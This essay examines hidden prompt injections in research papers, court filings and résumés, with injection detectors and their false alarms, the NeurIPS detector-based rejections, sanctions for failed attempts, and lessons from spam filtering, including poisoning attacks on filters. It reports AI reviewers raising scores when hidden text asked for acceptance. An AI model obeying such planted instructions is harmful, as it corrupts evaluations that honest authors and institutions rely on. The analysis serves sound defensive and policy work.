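Shire and Kim tested this explanation directly. They collected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets, all about subjects such as security, system prompts and instructions, and wrote another 600 themselves. Their most accurate detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of the public prompts on these subjects and 48% of their own. They then wrote 419 more harmless examples and added them to the detector's training data. False alarms on their own prompts fell to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts, which are closer to what real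 people write, stayed at 31%. Using more of these examples made no clear difference. Shire and Kim did not test whether training examples from public sources would have worked better.

Raising the threshold for a flag doesn't solve the problem either, because the harmless prompts that the detector got wrong usually received very high scores. About 32% of the harmless security-related prompts scored above 0.9 out of 1, and most of the rest scored below 0.1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each of the three detectors they had trained, and no threshold kept overall accuracy high while flagging fewer than 10% of the public prompts.

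In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) try to remove the incentive to rely on single words. Their model compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each account for the whole text, and it flags fewer harmless prompts that look unsafe. But they designed it to find harmful content, so it is unclear how much it would help with prompt injection.

### Who would be flagged?

People who write about AI security would be wrongly flagged most often. Suppose a workshop on the subject receives 1,000 papers, ten of which contain a hidden prompt, and Shire and Kim's detector performs the same on papers as on the public prompts. It would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 310 innocent papers, so only about 3% of the flagged papers would contain a hidden prompt.

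A request from someone trying to prevent attacks can look just like an attack. The simplest of Shire and Kim's trained detectors gave a score of 0.72 to a question about why a certain phrase would be risky in a legal research tool, and 0.85 to a request for help making such a tool harder to hijack. A plain list of suspicious phrases did even worse, catching 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and flagging 23% of the harmless security-related prompts.

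These prompts are a deliberately hard test, and Shire and Kim warn that the results don't predict the false positive rate in everyday use. A conference also can't assume that the rate for these short prompts applies to whole papers, which could cause false alarms more often because they are much longer. The most accurate detector reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a conference would have to cut a 10,000-token paper into about 20 pieces. If each innocent piece has a 1.2% chance of causing a false alarm, and the pieces are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.988^20, or about 21%. The real figure would probably be lower, because pieces of the same paper resemble each other.

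Lawyers may have a similar problem. Shire and Kim tested two of their detectors on harmless text from four specialised fields. Both flagged about 25% of the legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights, but only about 1% of the financial texts and no more than 0.2% of the medical ones. One detector's legal figure varied widely between training runs. Even so, a court should be very cautious about scanning filings with a detector that nobody has tested on legal writing.

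False alarms could also make whole groups of people look dishonest. In one of the résumé collections, the main detector flagged 1.29% of applicants from Asia and 1.23% from Europe, but 1.01% from North America. Zhang and colleagues suggest differences between job markets and application customs as possible reasons, and they warn employers not to judge individuals by such figures. Another possible reason is that templates and file converters differ between countries. The hand checks didn't measure precision by region, so false alarms could account for part of the gap.

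### The NeurIPS position papers

In June 2026 the NeurIPS conference rejected 178 papers, largely because of scores from an AI-writing detector. The organisers didn't accuse anyone of trying to sway an evaluator, and a paper written by a chatbot doesn't necessarily contain anything meant to do so. But the case shows what can happen when an institution acts on flags that nobody can check by looking at the document. A person can open a résumé and confirm that it contains hidden text, but can't inspect a paragraph and confirm that a chatbot wrote it.

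The papers were submissions to the position paper track, which publishes arguments for a point of view. The track's rules required people to write the papers themselves, apart from copy-editing and similar minor changes, and to declare how they had used AI. The chairs checked 969 submissions with Pangram, which splits a paper into passages and classifies each one. A paper's score is the share of passages that Pangram classifies as AI-generated. According to NeurIPS's published account, the chairs sorted the papers as follows.

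| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

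The 178 rejections came to 18.4% of submissions, and the 123 requests for evidence to another 12.7%.

Pangram normally classifies passages of 250 to 350 words, so a passage can count as AI-generated even if a person wrote part of it. To avoid false positives, the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words, which reduced the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also tested Pangram at its normal setting on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT existed, and none scored even 50%.

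To test permitted and forbidden uses, the chairs had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edit, rewrite or replace ten passages from the 2022 papers. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden passages and none of those with permitted edits, such as proofreading. The chairs also had ChatGPT write ten position papers. With the shorter passages, all ten scored at least 70%, and seven scored at least 90%.

The 159 older papers are the best evidence that the detector rarely flags human-written papers. By the rule of three, they show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.9% of such papers would score 50% or more, or at most about 18 of the 969 submissions. Audits by Pangram and by outsiders put the false positive rate below 0.1%, or at most about one submission. The ten edited passages are much weaker evidence. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages, there would be about a 6% chance that it flagged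 none of the ten. But a paper needed far more than one flagged passage to be at risk.

A detector's flags are also more likely to be correct when rule-breaking is common, which helps the chairs more than someone looking for hidden prompts. Suppose that 30% of the authors broke the rule, and that the detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 1.9% of the others. Then 94% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of the authors broke the rule, about 27% would be. If rule-breaking was common in this track, most of the 178 papers probably did break the rule.

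Nearly all the evidence for how common AI-generated text was comes from one detector, Pangram. The chairs also used it to compare the track with other conferences and earlier years. The 2022 papers are an independent check, but only on how people wrote in 2022. If researchers who read a lot of chatbot prose have since begun to write like chatbots, the 2022 papers wouldn't reveal the resulting false alarms.

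Some of the conditions in the table are more directly circular. An author with one rejected paper faced a lower threshold on the next, which treats the first rejection as independent evidence. But if Pangram misclassifies someone's natural style, it will probably do so in everything that person writes, so two false flags on the same author are hardly less likely than one.

The rule about declarations was even harder on innocent authors, because truthfully denying AI use made rejection more likely if the detector wrongly flagged their paper. A paper whose author declared no AI use could be rejected with a score of 50%, whereas one whose author admitted to some use was safe below 80%. The chairs treated denials more strictly because a high score combined with a denial suggests that the author lied.

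In *Pangram is not an oracle*, a newsletter post about a prize-winning short story that a journalist had accused of being AI-generated, Emily (2026) asks what a detector's claimed accuracy means for a single text. The NeurIPS false positive rate of below 1.9% is informative about the 969 papers as a group, but an accused author needs to know whether something unusual about their own paper misled the detector.

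ICML's planted phrases avoided this difficulty, and the conference used no general detector of AI-written text, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

### Appeals without a published result

The 178 rejections were "not subject to appeal under standard circumstances". For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule, or the papers would be rejected. The chairs deliberately made authors prove compliance, arguing that those who use AI heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule, and that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of telling them apart.

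The chairs asked for a link to an online version of the paper with its editing history. The authors had to identify one version from before they used AI and another from just after the AI's largest edits, and show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. This is a reasonable request to someone who used AI within the rules, but an author who used none has no such versions to identify, and one who wrote offline may have no editing history at all. The chairs said that they might accept equivalent evidence, but such authors still have no clear way to prove their innocence.

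The same track had been more cautious the year before, in 2025, when it rejected papers without full review for other reasons. According to NeurIPS, the chairs considered each of those papers in two independent passes and were thinking about a public appeals process because their criteria were so subjective.

The June newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) repeated the numbers of rejections and requests for evidence. Searches in early December 2026 found no published figures on how many of the 123 authors sent evidence or how many kept their papers. Those figures would be the first direct indication of how often the detector was wrong, though only for the 123 papers whose authors had a chance to reply.

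## Should a failed attempt count against the submission or its author?

In an experiment published in late 2025, a language model found a hidden request for acceptance in a research paper and gave the paper 1 out of 10. A score is supposed to show the organisers how good a paper is, but this one showed only that the model had found the request. A real author who hid such a request might still deserve some punishment.

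### One paper marked down

The experiment comes from *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 400 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024, half accepted and half rejected, and added a hidden request for acceptance to a copy of each. Three models, all now outdated, reviewed both versions.

| Model | ICLR average, without → with the prompt | NeurIPS average, without → with the prompt |
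|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.54 → 5.86 | 5.51 → 5.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.37 → 4.82 | 4.72 → 5.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.48 → 4.49 | 4.89 → 4.79 |

The prompt had no measurable effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models raised their scores by an average of a third to half a point, and those increases were statistically significant.

The evidence that models penalise hidden prompts is much weaker. The paper's abstract says that a hidden prompt sometimes lowers the score if the model detects it, but this claim is based on two reviews. GPT-4o mini gave two of the manipulated ICLR papers unusually low scores, a 1 and a 3. The researchers read both reviews and found that the model had marked down the paper with the 1 because of the prompt, but they don't say the same about the other. That makes one confirmed penalty in 1,200 manipulated reviews, though there may have been smaller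 deductions that nobody looked for. In the Wharton study, Wanjura and colleagues ran about 8,600 manipulated trials with the same model, and it never mentioned the added text.

Newer evidence that AI evaluators penalize failed attempts is suggestive at best. Teo and colleagues' AI reviewer pointed out the added text in 8 of 50 papers, and its scores were about three times as spread out once the papers contained that text. Penalties could explain the wider spread. If the reviewer had taken 4 points off each of those eight papers and added 1 point to each of the other 42, the average change would be 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.83, close to the reported 0.26 and 1.85. But other patterns would fit equally well. Li, Filippov and colleagues reported slight falls in Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores for student answers, which could also be a mild penalty or just noise.

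So a hidden prompt can seriously harm its author, but this seems to happen rarely and unpredictably. It would be a mistake for an institution to make that harm routine by telling its evaluator to deduct points whenever it finds a hidden prompt.

### What a lowered score hides

An institution that finds a hidden prompt has to decide how good the work is and whether the author misbehaved. Anyone can judge the work by reading it, but a finding of misconduct depends on who hid the text, what they meant by it and which rules applied. If a model lowers the score because of the hidden prompt, it combines both judgments in one number, and nobody can tell whether a 3 is a fair score for a weak paper or a 7 with four points taken off.

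The author can't appeal the deduction because nobody has told them about it. If the model was wrong, perhaps because the paper quoted a hidden prompt as an example, the mistake will probably never be discovered. Even Sören Auer, a human reviewer, corrected his mistaken rejection at NeurIPS only because he found a second prompt.

Deductions also make scores hard to compare. If 1,000 authors hid a prompt and their evaluators noticed it as rarely as the frontier models in the Wharton study mentioned it, about 14 would lose points. Which 14 would depend largely on the model used and where they had put the text. Even a model that notices hidden prompts may treat them inconsistently. Teo and colleagues' system treated most of the eight cases as severe ethical violations but others as "accidents" that the authors should clean up, although the researchers had planted the text every time.

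An explicit instruction might make the deductions more consistent, since models lower their scores when told to. When Bonifazi and colleagues asked for a rejection, average scores from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by about 1.4 to 1.7 points. But these scores contained little information about quality to begin with. In 15 of 24 comparisons, the models' scores for accepted and rejected papers did not differ significantly, and a deduction of that size would obscure any difference there was.

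One could object that honesty is part of quality. Readers can't check most of the data in a scientific paper, so if an author tries to cheat the reviewer, readers have a reason to doubt the data too. An employer may reasonably not want to hire someone who tried to trick the screening software. Both points seem right to me, but in response a person should examine the data, or turn the candidate down for dishonesty and say so.

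### Why punish an attempt that failed?

If a failed attempt shouldn't affect the submission's score, the author may still deserve a separate sanction. ICML's comparison with bribery suggests so, since offering a bribe is wrong even if the official refuses it. ICLR has taken a similar position in its 2026 policy, which classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, as Li, Xiong and colleagues note.

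Criminal law generally punishes attempts, including some that could never have worked. England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 covers attempts at crimes that were impossible in the circumstances, and in 1986 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who believed he was dealing with illegal drugs when the package contained harmless plant matter. An author whose hidden prompt reaches a human reviewer, with no model involved, is in much the same position.

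Another reason to ignore the outcome is that it depends on luck. The same text can change one model's assessment but not another's, and an author who hides a prompt usually doesn't know which model, if any, will read it. Whether the attempt succeeds then depends on the reviewer's choice of software.

Punishing only successful attempts would also be impractical, because an institution can rarely tell which ones succeeded, especially if a reviewer privately used an unknown model.

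How severe the sanction should be is a separate question, and legal systems differ on it. German law allows courts to punish an attempt more leniently than the completed crime, while the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, grades most attempts as seriously as the crime itself. A lighter sanction for a known failure seems defensible, because a failed prompt doesn't take a place from an honest author, as a successful one may. The law also requires proof of intent, which a hidden prompt in a file doesn't always provide.

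### When trying is free

Another reason for sanctions is to deter future attempts. If a hidden prompt has a chance *p* of working and failure carries no penalty, an author can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, this is 23% after five tries and 64% after twenty.

Now suppose that the institution catches a share *q* of the tries and bars anyone it catches from submitting again. Each try then ends in success, in discovery, or in an unnoticed failure that lets the author try again. The chance of succeeding within *n* tries becomes

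*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*n*]

| Share of tries caught (*q*) | Success within 5 tries | Success within 20 tries | Success with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 64% | 100% |
| 1.4% | 22% | 57% | 78% |
| 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The 1.4% row uses the Wharton reporting rate. Even a permanent ban would give very little protection to an institution that relied on its evaluator to report attempts, because almost everyone who failed could try again. An institution that caught a fifth of attempts by other means would be far better protected.

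Detection also affects how harsh a penalty has to be. An author who cares only about the odds will try if *p* times the gain from success exceeds *q* times the loss from discovery. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 1.4%, the loss has to be about 3.6 times the gain to deter them. If *q* is 50%, a loss of a tenth of the gain is enough. An institution that finds most attempts can therefore be more lenient.

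Rejecting the paper may be a weaker deterrent than it seems. ICML accepted about 27% of papers in 2026, so a typical paper rejected for a hidden prompt would probably have been rejected anyway. Authors with the weakest papers lose the least from this penalty, and they would also benefit most from a dishonest review.

It is uncertain whether real authors respond to such incentives. Wang and colleagues caution against assuming that a defence or policy deters anyone just because a conference has adopted it, and they found little direct evidence on how authors adapt to new rules.

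### Who put the text there?

The bribery comparison works only if the institution knows who offered the bribe. A hidden prompt shows only that somebody with access to the file added it. It could have been one of five authors, an agency that prepared the document, or the organisers themselves, as at NeurIPS. Rejecting a joint paper also punishes co-authors who, like Frank Rudzicz, knew nothing about the prompt. ICML's 2026 sanctions against reviewers had the same problem.

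A rival could also plant a hidden prompt in someone else's submission. No publicly reported case seems to involve this, but an automatic penalty would create a motive. A hidden request for praise normally suggests that the author wrote it, since the author stands to benefit. If every such request led to rejection, a rival would stand to benefit too, and the request would be weaker evidence of who wrote it. The rival could insert it through a shared draft or a borrowed template. An evaluator that silently deducts points would be especially easy to exploit, because the victim would never learn of the accusation.

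Some hidden text suggests that someone other than the author wrote it. An author has no obvious reason to ask for a bad review of their own paper, for example. Search Engine Journal describes a July 2026 study by Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin that tested hidden instructions for negative reviews as well as positive ones.

These doubts are a reason to investigate before imposing a sanction. Earlier drafts, editing histories and separate questions to each author may show who added the text. If they don't, the institution can still remove the text and evaluate the work without blaming anyone.

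### Authors who say they set a trap

Some authors admit that they inserted hidden prompts but deny that this was wrong. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026), a contributor rejects the charge of misconduct and calls hidden prompts a sting operation that affects only reviewers who aren't doing their job. On this view, the prompts also discourage reviewers from handing papers to a chatbot.

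Hidden prompts might deter reviewers from using AI if reviewers knew that such prompts were common. But a sting normally exposes somebody, and an author whose hidden request for praise produces a glowing review has every reason to keep quiet about it. The reviewer faces no consequences, while other authors may lose a place at the conference. Calling the prompt a trap is an even weaker defence where the rules allow reviewers some use of AI, or where the organisers run an AI reviewer themselves.

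Lin's objection that a real trap wouldn't need to favour its author also still applies. Torrielli and colleagues draw the same distinction, using the name "integrity probes" for hidden instructions that reveal AI use, for example by making the model refuse the task. An institution can therefore apply a fairly simple test without knowing the author's intent, by asking what would have happened if a model had obeyed the text. If the author would have received a better verdict, calling the text a trap doesn't change much. If the text would only have revealed that a model was used, the author may have broken a rule about hidden text but hasn't tried to cheat.

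### A paper rejected before review

The anonymous author whom Nil Mamano interviewed for the Blog of the APA had a paper desk-rejected, so the prompt never reached a reviewer. According to Mamano, the prompt didn't explicitly violate the conference's policies at the time. The author realised it was a problem only when the conference rejected the paper for "scientific misconduct".

The lack of an explicit rule is a fair complaint, but not a complete defence. The author knew that the prompt had to stay hidden from the reviewer to work, and said that being sneaky was the goal. A general duty of honesty arguably prohibits that. Still, without a specific rule, a warning seems a better response to a first offence than a lasting mark on someone's record.

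The author added the prompt without consulting the co-authors. They were fine with it when they found out after the rejection, but the conference couldn't have known they would be, and other co-authors might have been furious.

The author still doesn't think the prompt was wrong, but would now choose one that didn't ask for a good review, since that might not risk rejection. This is one person's account, but it is what deterrence would look like. The change also depended on the conference giving its reason. If a model had lowered the score without explanation, the author would probably have blamed another lazy reviewer and tried again.

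### A litigant ordered to file on paper

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion containing hidden instructions to any AI system that read it. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI Litigators Must Read Between the Lines Literally* calls this apparently the first confirmed prompt injection aimed at an American court. The instructions were to produce output that agreed with the filing and treated a clerk's earlier decision against him as an error. Judge Walter Spader noticed the text while reading the motion and ordered him to explain himself.

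In the resulting decision of 6 August, *Elliot v. New York Bariatric Group*, the judge held that the hidden text's failure was no excuse: "The wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). The text had no effect on any ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. The judge compared it to a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. Connecticut's new rules on AI didn't cover hidden prompts, so he relied on the general duty of candour and the court's power to protect its own proceedings.

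The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's AI systems, because some orders were a single word long and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. But after the court warned him about concealed text, he hid more of it, including on the morning of the hearing. He said those later messages were a joke. The judge didn't believe the explanation and called the continued hiding "stunning".

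The judge's argument that concealment is itself evidence of malice doesn't apply easily to other settings. The judge reasoned that the plaintiff could have addressed any AI system in visible words, but ICML's organisers also hid instructions in papers, and nobody thinks they were trying to win a favourable review. The stronger evidence of malice in this case is that the instructions asked for a result that favoured the plaintiff and that he kept hiding text after a warning.

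The judge chose a mild sanction that closely fitted the offence. The plaintiff had misused electronic filing by hiding text, so the judge required him to file on paper, calling this the narrowest measure that would reliably work. The lawsuit continued, and the technology blog Techdirt reports that the court criticised the complaint's lack of focus in a separate ruling. The court therefore penalised the plaintiff for the hidden text but assessed his legal arguments on their own.

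Techdirt also mentions lawyers who were fined for trying the same thing in a Brazilian labour court. A heavier penalty for professionals makes sense because they can't plead ignorance of their duties to the court.

### A paper retracted after publication

In July 2025, searches of published, peer-reviewed papers found no hidden prompts. By November 2026, at least one paper containing a hidden prompt had appeared in a journal. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) identifies the journal as *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, published by Taylor & Francis. The publisher retracted the paper and said the paper had breached editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

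The paper had five authors. They confirmed adding the prompt to a revised version of the manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), which relies on Retraction Watch for this detail. Their confession rules out the possibility that a rival added the prompt, but some of the five may not have known about it at the time.

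It also doesn't show whether the prompt worked. The reviewers may have read the revision themselves, or used a model that ignored the prompt. Such prompts can work, though. Tomorrow's Publisher describes an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* in which hidden instructions raised the share of simulated medical reviews recommending acceptance from none to nearly all in some conditions. The models also became worse at finding scientific flaws.

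That uncertainty is the best argument for retraction. A journal vouches that a paper has passed a fair review, and Taylor & Francis could no longer be sure of that. But a retraction is also a warning not to rely on the findings, and a breach of policy doesn't make findings wrong. The publisher could instead have sent a clean version to new reviewers and published a notice about the misconduct. That would have separated the judgment of the findings from the judgment of the misconduct, but it would also have made more work for reviewers and given authors who had cheated a second chance. As it stands, the retraction may have removed sound work from the literature, and if the findings are flawed, readers still won't know how.

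Retraction Watch describes another case that is harder to judge. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a request for a good review in a figure in a preprint. The journal version doesn't contain the request. The authors may have removed it before they submitted the paper, or the reviewers may have received a version that still had it. Only the journal's files could show which version was submitted, and therefore whether there was an attempt to manipulate the journal's review.

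Existing misconduct rules don't clearly address manipulation aimed at AI, according to a *Research Integrity and Peer Review* study of 194 researchers, reviewers and editors, cited by Tomorrow's Publisher.

### Where does manipulation end?

Hidden prompts are easy to recognise as attempts to influence a machine, but rewriting is not. Rewriting can also raise scores from some AI reviewers without changing the science, though Wang and colleagues accept that such a rise may simply reflect clearer presentation. An author who clarifies a confusing introduction deserves thanks, even though the change adds no evidence.

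A more useful test for manipulation than concealment alone is whether the author could tell a human judge about the change, and the reason for it, without undermining its purpose. Someone who paid an editor to improve their English could easily do so, but someone who hid a request for acceptance could not. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, since a sentence demanding full marks is manipulation even in plain sight. It doesn't have to contain an order either, since hidden keywords in a résumé are also manipulation.

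The difficult case is an author who has a model score many versions and submits the one with the highest score. People have always tried out drafts on colleagues, but a version that a colleague understands better will probably be clearer to other readers, while a model's preference may have nothing to do with clarity. Suppose, for illustration, that differences in wording give a model's scores a standard deviation of half a point. The best of ten versions would then score about 0.8 points above the average version, if the author could measure each one accurately. That is more than the hidden prompts gained in Bonifazi and colleagues' experiment, and selecting a version this way leaves no trace in the paper.

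An institution that tried to punish this would have to guess people's motives from their prose style. It would probably accuse some people who had used software to correct their English, and others who simply write the way models prefer. The fair response to such gains is to fix or replace the evaluator, since nothing in the submission could prove an offence.

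## What did spam filtering learn about blocking too much?

Email providers have been filtering spam for more than two decades, while spammers have kept changing their methods. Early filters were already good at catching spam, but making sure legitimate mail reached its reader was harder. Much of what helped was how providers handled messages after flagging them.

### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

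The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to recognise spam. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of it and wrongly flagged 1.2% of good mail. Catching the last few percent was much harder, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. So in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), he used a program to compare about 4,000 spam messages with about 4,000 good ones and find which words distinguished them.

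For each word, let *b* be the number of times it occurs in the spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and let *g* be the same figure for good mail. The word's spam probability is

*p* = *b* / (*b* + 2*g*)

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

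spam score = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)]

The filter in "A Plan for Spam" treats a message as spam if it scores above 0.9. Two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 are enough to give a score of 0.9997.

The 2 in the first formula protects good mail. Graham thought that for most people, missing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving spam, so he counted every word in good mail twice. (He found the factor of two by trial and error and didn't derive it from the ten.) Suppose that a word occurs 40 times in the 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in the 4,000 good ones. Its probability is 0.8 without the doubling and 0.67 with it. A message with several such words and no other evidence either way would get these scores:

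| Words of this kind | Score without doubling | Score with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.94 |

The doubling raises the number of such words needed to block the message from two to four. But it doesn't protect a legitimate sender who uses words the filter has seen only in spam, because their count in good mail is zero, and twice zero is still zero.

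Innocent words also count in a message's favour. One of Graham's good messages contained the word "color", which had a spam probability of 0.92 and would have blocked the message by itself, but words about programming easily outweighed it. Some prompt-injection detectors seem to react to the word "ignore" without weighing the innocent words around it. Graham also trained the filter on his own mail, which helped. He received many messages about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. He reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no good ones.

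A year later, spammers were writing messages specifically to beat such filters, and they were mostly failing. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his filter caught over 99.7% of spam. He could measure this because he would see any spam it missed in his inbox. A university with an AI grader can't measure its misses this way, because a grade raised by a hidden prompt looks like any other grade.

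Blocked good mail was harder to notice than missed spam. Graham warned that blocking good mail becomes more dangerous as a filter improves, because people stop checking what it catches. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he argued that this error is so much worse than missing spam that designers should treat it as "a different kind of error".

### Innocent neighbours on a blocklist

A Bayesian filter at least examines the message, whereas a blocklist goes by the server that sent it or the websites it links to, which many senders may share. If enough recipients mark mail from one server address as spam, Google blocks every sender who uses that address, according to MxToolbox (2025), a company that sells email tools. A small business can therefore have its email blocked because of a stranger who uses the same server.

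Shared servers can also protect spammers. Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, complained that spammers were sending mail through Google's shared servers to use its legitimate customers as "human shields". Spamhaus couldn't block those servers without blocking the customers too.

Many Republican campaigns in the US collect donations through WinRed, and their emails all link to the same WinRed site. In a well-documented case from the summer of 2025, Gmail began putting warnings on emails with WinRed links and sending them to spam. One cause was a blocklist from SURBL, a Dutch company that lists websites linked to in spam, according to a New York Post report that Horton (2025) reposted.

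The conservative site Townhall reported that Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, sent pairs of emails that were identical except for the donation link. The emails with a WinRed link went to spam, while those with a link to ActBlue, the main Democratic platform, reached the inbox. Targeted Victory said that other firms' campaigns had the same problem. If that is right, the filter penalized the link rather than the sender, so it also blocked campaigns with good emailing practices.

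SURBL still had grounds for the listing. The security journalist Krebs (2025) spoke to SURBL and to an Estonian company that monitors spamtraps, unused email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. Both said WinRed emails hit their traps far more often than ActBlue emails did. The Estonian company's data showed nearly four times as many hits from WinRed emails in the last week of July 2025. SURBL's chief executive said the politics of the messages were irrelevant and the senders had probably bought or harvested addresses.

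In July 2026, two university researchers, Cameron Ellis in Iowa and Lars Powell in Alabama, published an estimate of what spam filtering had cost Republican fundraisers. Barrabi (2026) reported their results in the New York Post, in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. Between 30 June and 15 September 2025, first-time WinRed donations fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Earlier that year, from February to April, they fell 83% on Outlook alone. The researchers estimated the total loss at 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million. The three main Republican national committees together raised $377 million that year.

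The dollar figure is somewhat doubtful because it comes to about $823 per missing donation, which is a lot for a first gift in response to an email. The estimate also includes campaigns with bad mailing lists, so it doesn't measure only the harm to innocent senders.

SURBL removed WinRed from its list on 20 August, but its email about the removal didn't explain why WinRed had been listed. Google later confirmed that it had stopped using SURBL's data. The trade site emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* argues that SURBL had done its job and that Google dropped it when the results became politically inconvenient. Even if the listing was accurate about WinRed's mail as a whole, it could have been unfair to many of the campaigns that used WinRed.

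### Attacks meant to make people give up on the filter

Spammers usually want their own messages to get through. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied attackers who instead want the filter to block everyone else's messages. They tested SpamBayes, a free filter that was based partly on Graham's ideas and had more than 700,000 downloads.

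The researchers assumed that an organisation regularly retrains its filter on the mail it receives, including mail from the attacker. The filter correctly learns that the attacker's messages are spam, but their content also makes it treat ordinary mail as suspicious. With about 100 of these messages in a training set of 10,000 (1%), SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good mail. The attack messages were very long, so they made up much more than 1% of the training text.

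At that point, the researchers concluded, most users would gain nothing from the filter. They would switch it off or keep searching their spam folders for real mail, and would see the spam either way. So the attack works by destroying users' trust in the filter, even if the filter lets no extra spam through.

In a second attack, the attacker tries to hide one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targeted messages even when the attacker knew only some of their wording. Here the attacker wants the victim to keep trusting the filter, because a victim who stops trusting it might search the spam folder and find the bid.

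Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. One measured how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy before adding it to the training data. In a small experiment, it caught every message from the first attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages, but it couldn't detect the second attack. The other defence adjusted the cut-off scores that SpamBayes uses to sort mail into good, spam and unsure. With the new cut-offs, the filter labelled no good mail as spam, but it labelled almost all the spam as unsure. The researchers point out that a filter that labels everything unsure saves no time. An institution that sends every doubtful submission to a member of staff could have the same problem.

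This exact method wouldn't work on an AI evaluator that doesn't learn from the submissions it judges, but an attacker could still have the same aim. Even a hidden prompt that changes no score could achieve it if the institution responds by abandoning a good evaluator, or by scanning so aggressively that it starts accusing honest people.

### Folders, signatures and published rules

Spam filters have always made mistakes, but email providers made those mistakes less harmful and easier to correct, most obviously by putting suspected spam in a folder instead of deleting it. The recipient can then recover a good message, but only by looking for it, which Nelson and colleagues assumed the typical user rarely does. In 2017, 24% of nonprofit email went to spam folders, at an average loss of $30,000 per organisation, according to a software company's study reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's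 *A Quarter of Nonprofit Emails End Up in Spam Folders, Study Finds* (2018).

Providers also began to verify the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. Under a standard called SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC lets the owner specify what should happen to mail that fails these checks. A provider can then judge a domain on its own record and rely less on the record of a server it shares with other senders. This wouldn't have helped the campaigns that used WinRed, because what they shared was a link inside their messages.

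Users can correct the filter as well. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) measured how much difference this makes by subscribing new email accounts to mail from candidates in the 2020 US elections. Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican candidates' emails to spam when nobody touched the accounts. In other accounts, the researchers moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox every five days, and after five rounds the figure was 5.34%. Just reading the emails changed almost nothing, and Outlook and Yahoo hardly responded to corrections.

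User reports meant to correct a spam filter can also make its errors worse. emailexpert's *The Red Flag Weekend* describes a Gmail failure that put red warnings on legitimate business emails. Users trusted the warnings and reported the emails as spam, which further damaged the senders' reputations. These reports looked like independent evidence against the senders, but the filter's mistake had prompted them.

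Finally, providers published what they expect of senders. Since 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have set requirements for anyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must authenticate their mail and let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click. If recipients report more than 0.3% of a sender's mail as spam, Google stops helping that sender with delivery problems. Google keeps the workings of its filter secret, but a dashboard shows senders which requirements they meet, so an honest sender can find out what to fix. Knowing the rules doesn't help a spammer much, because recipients will go on reporting unwanted mail.

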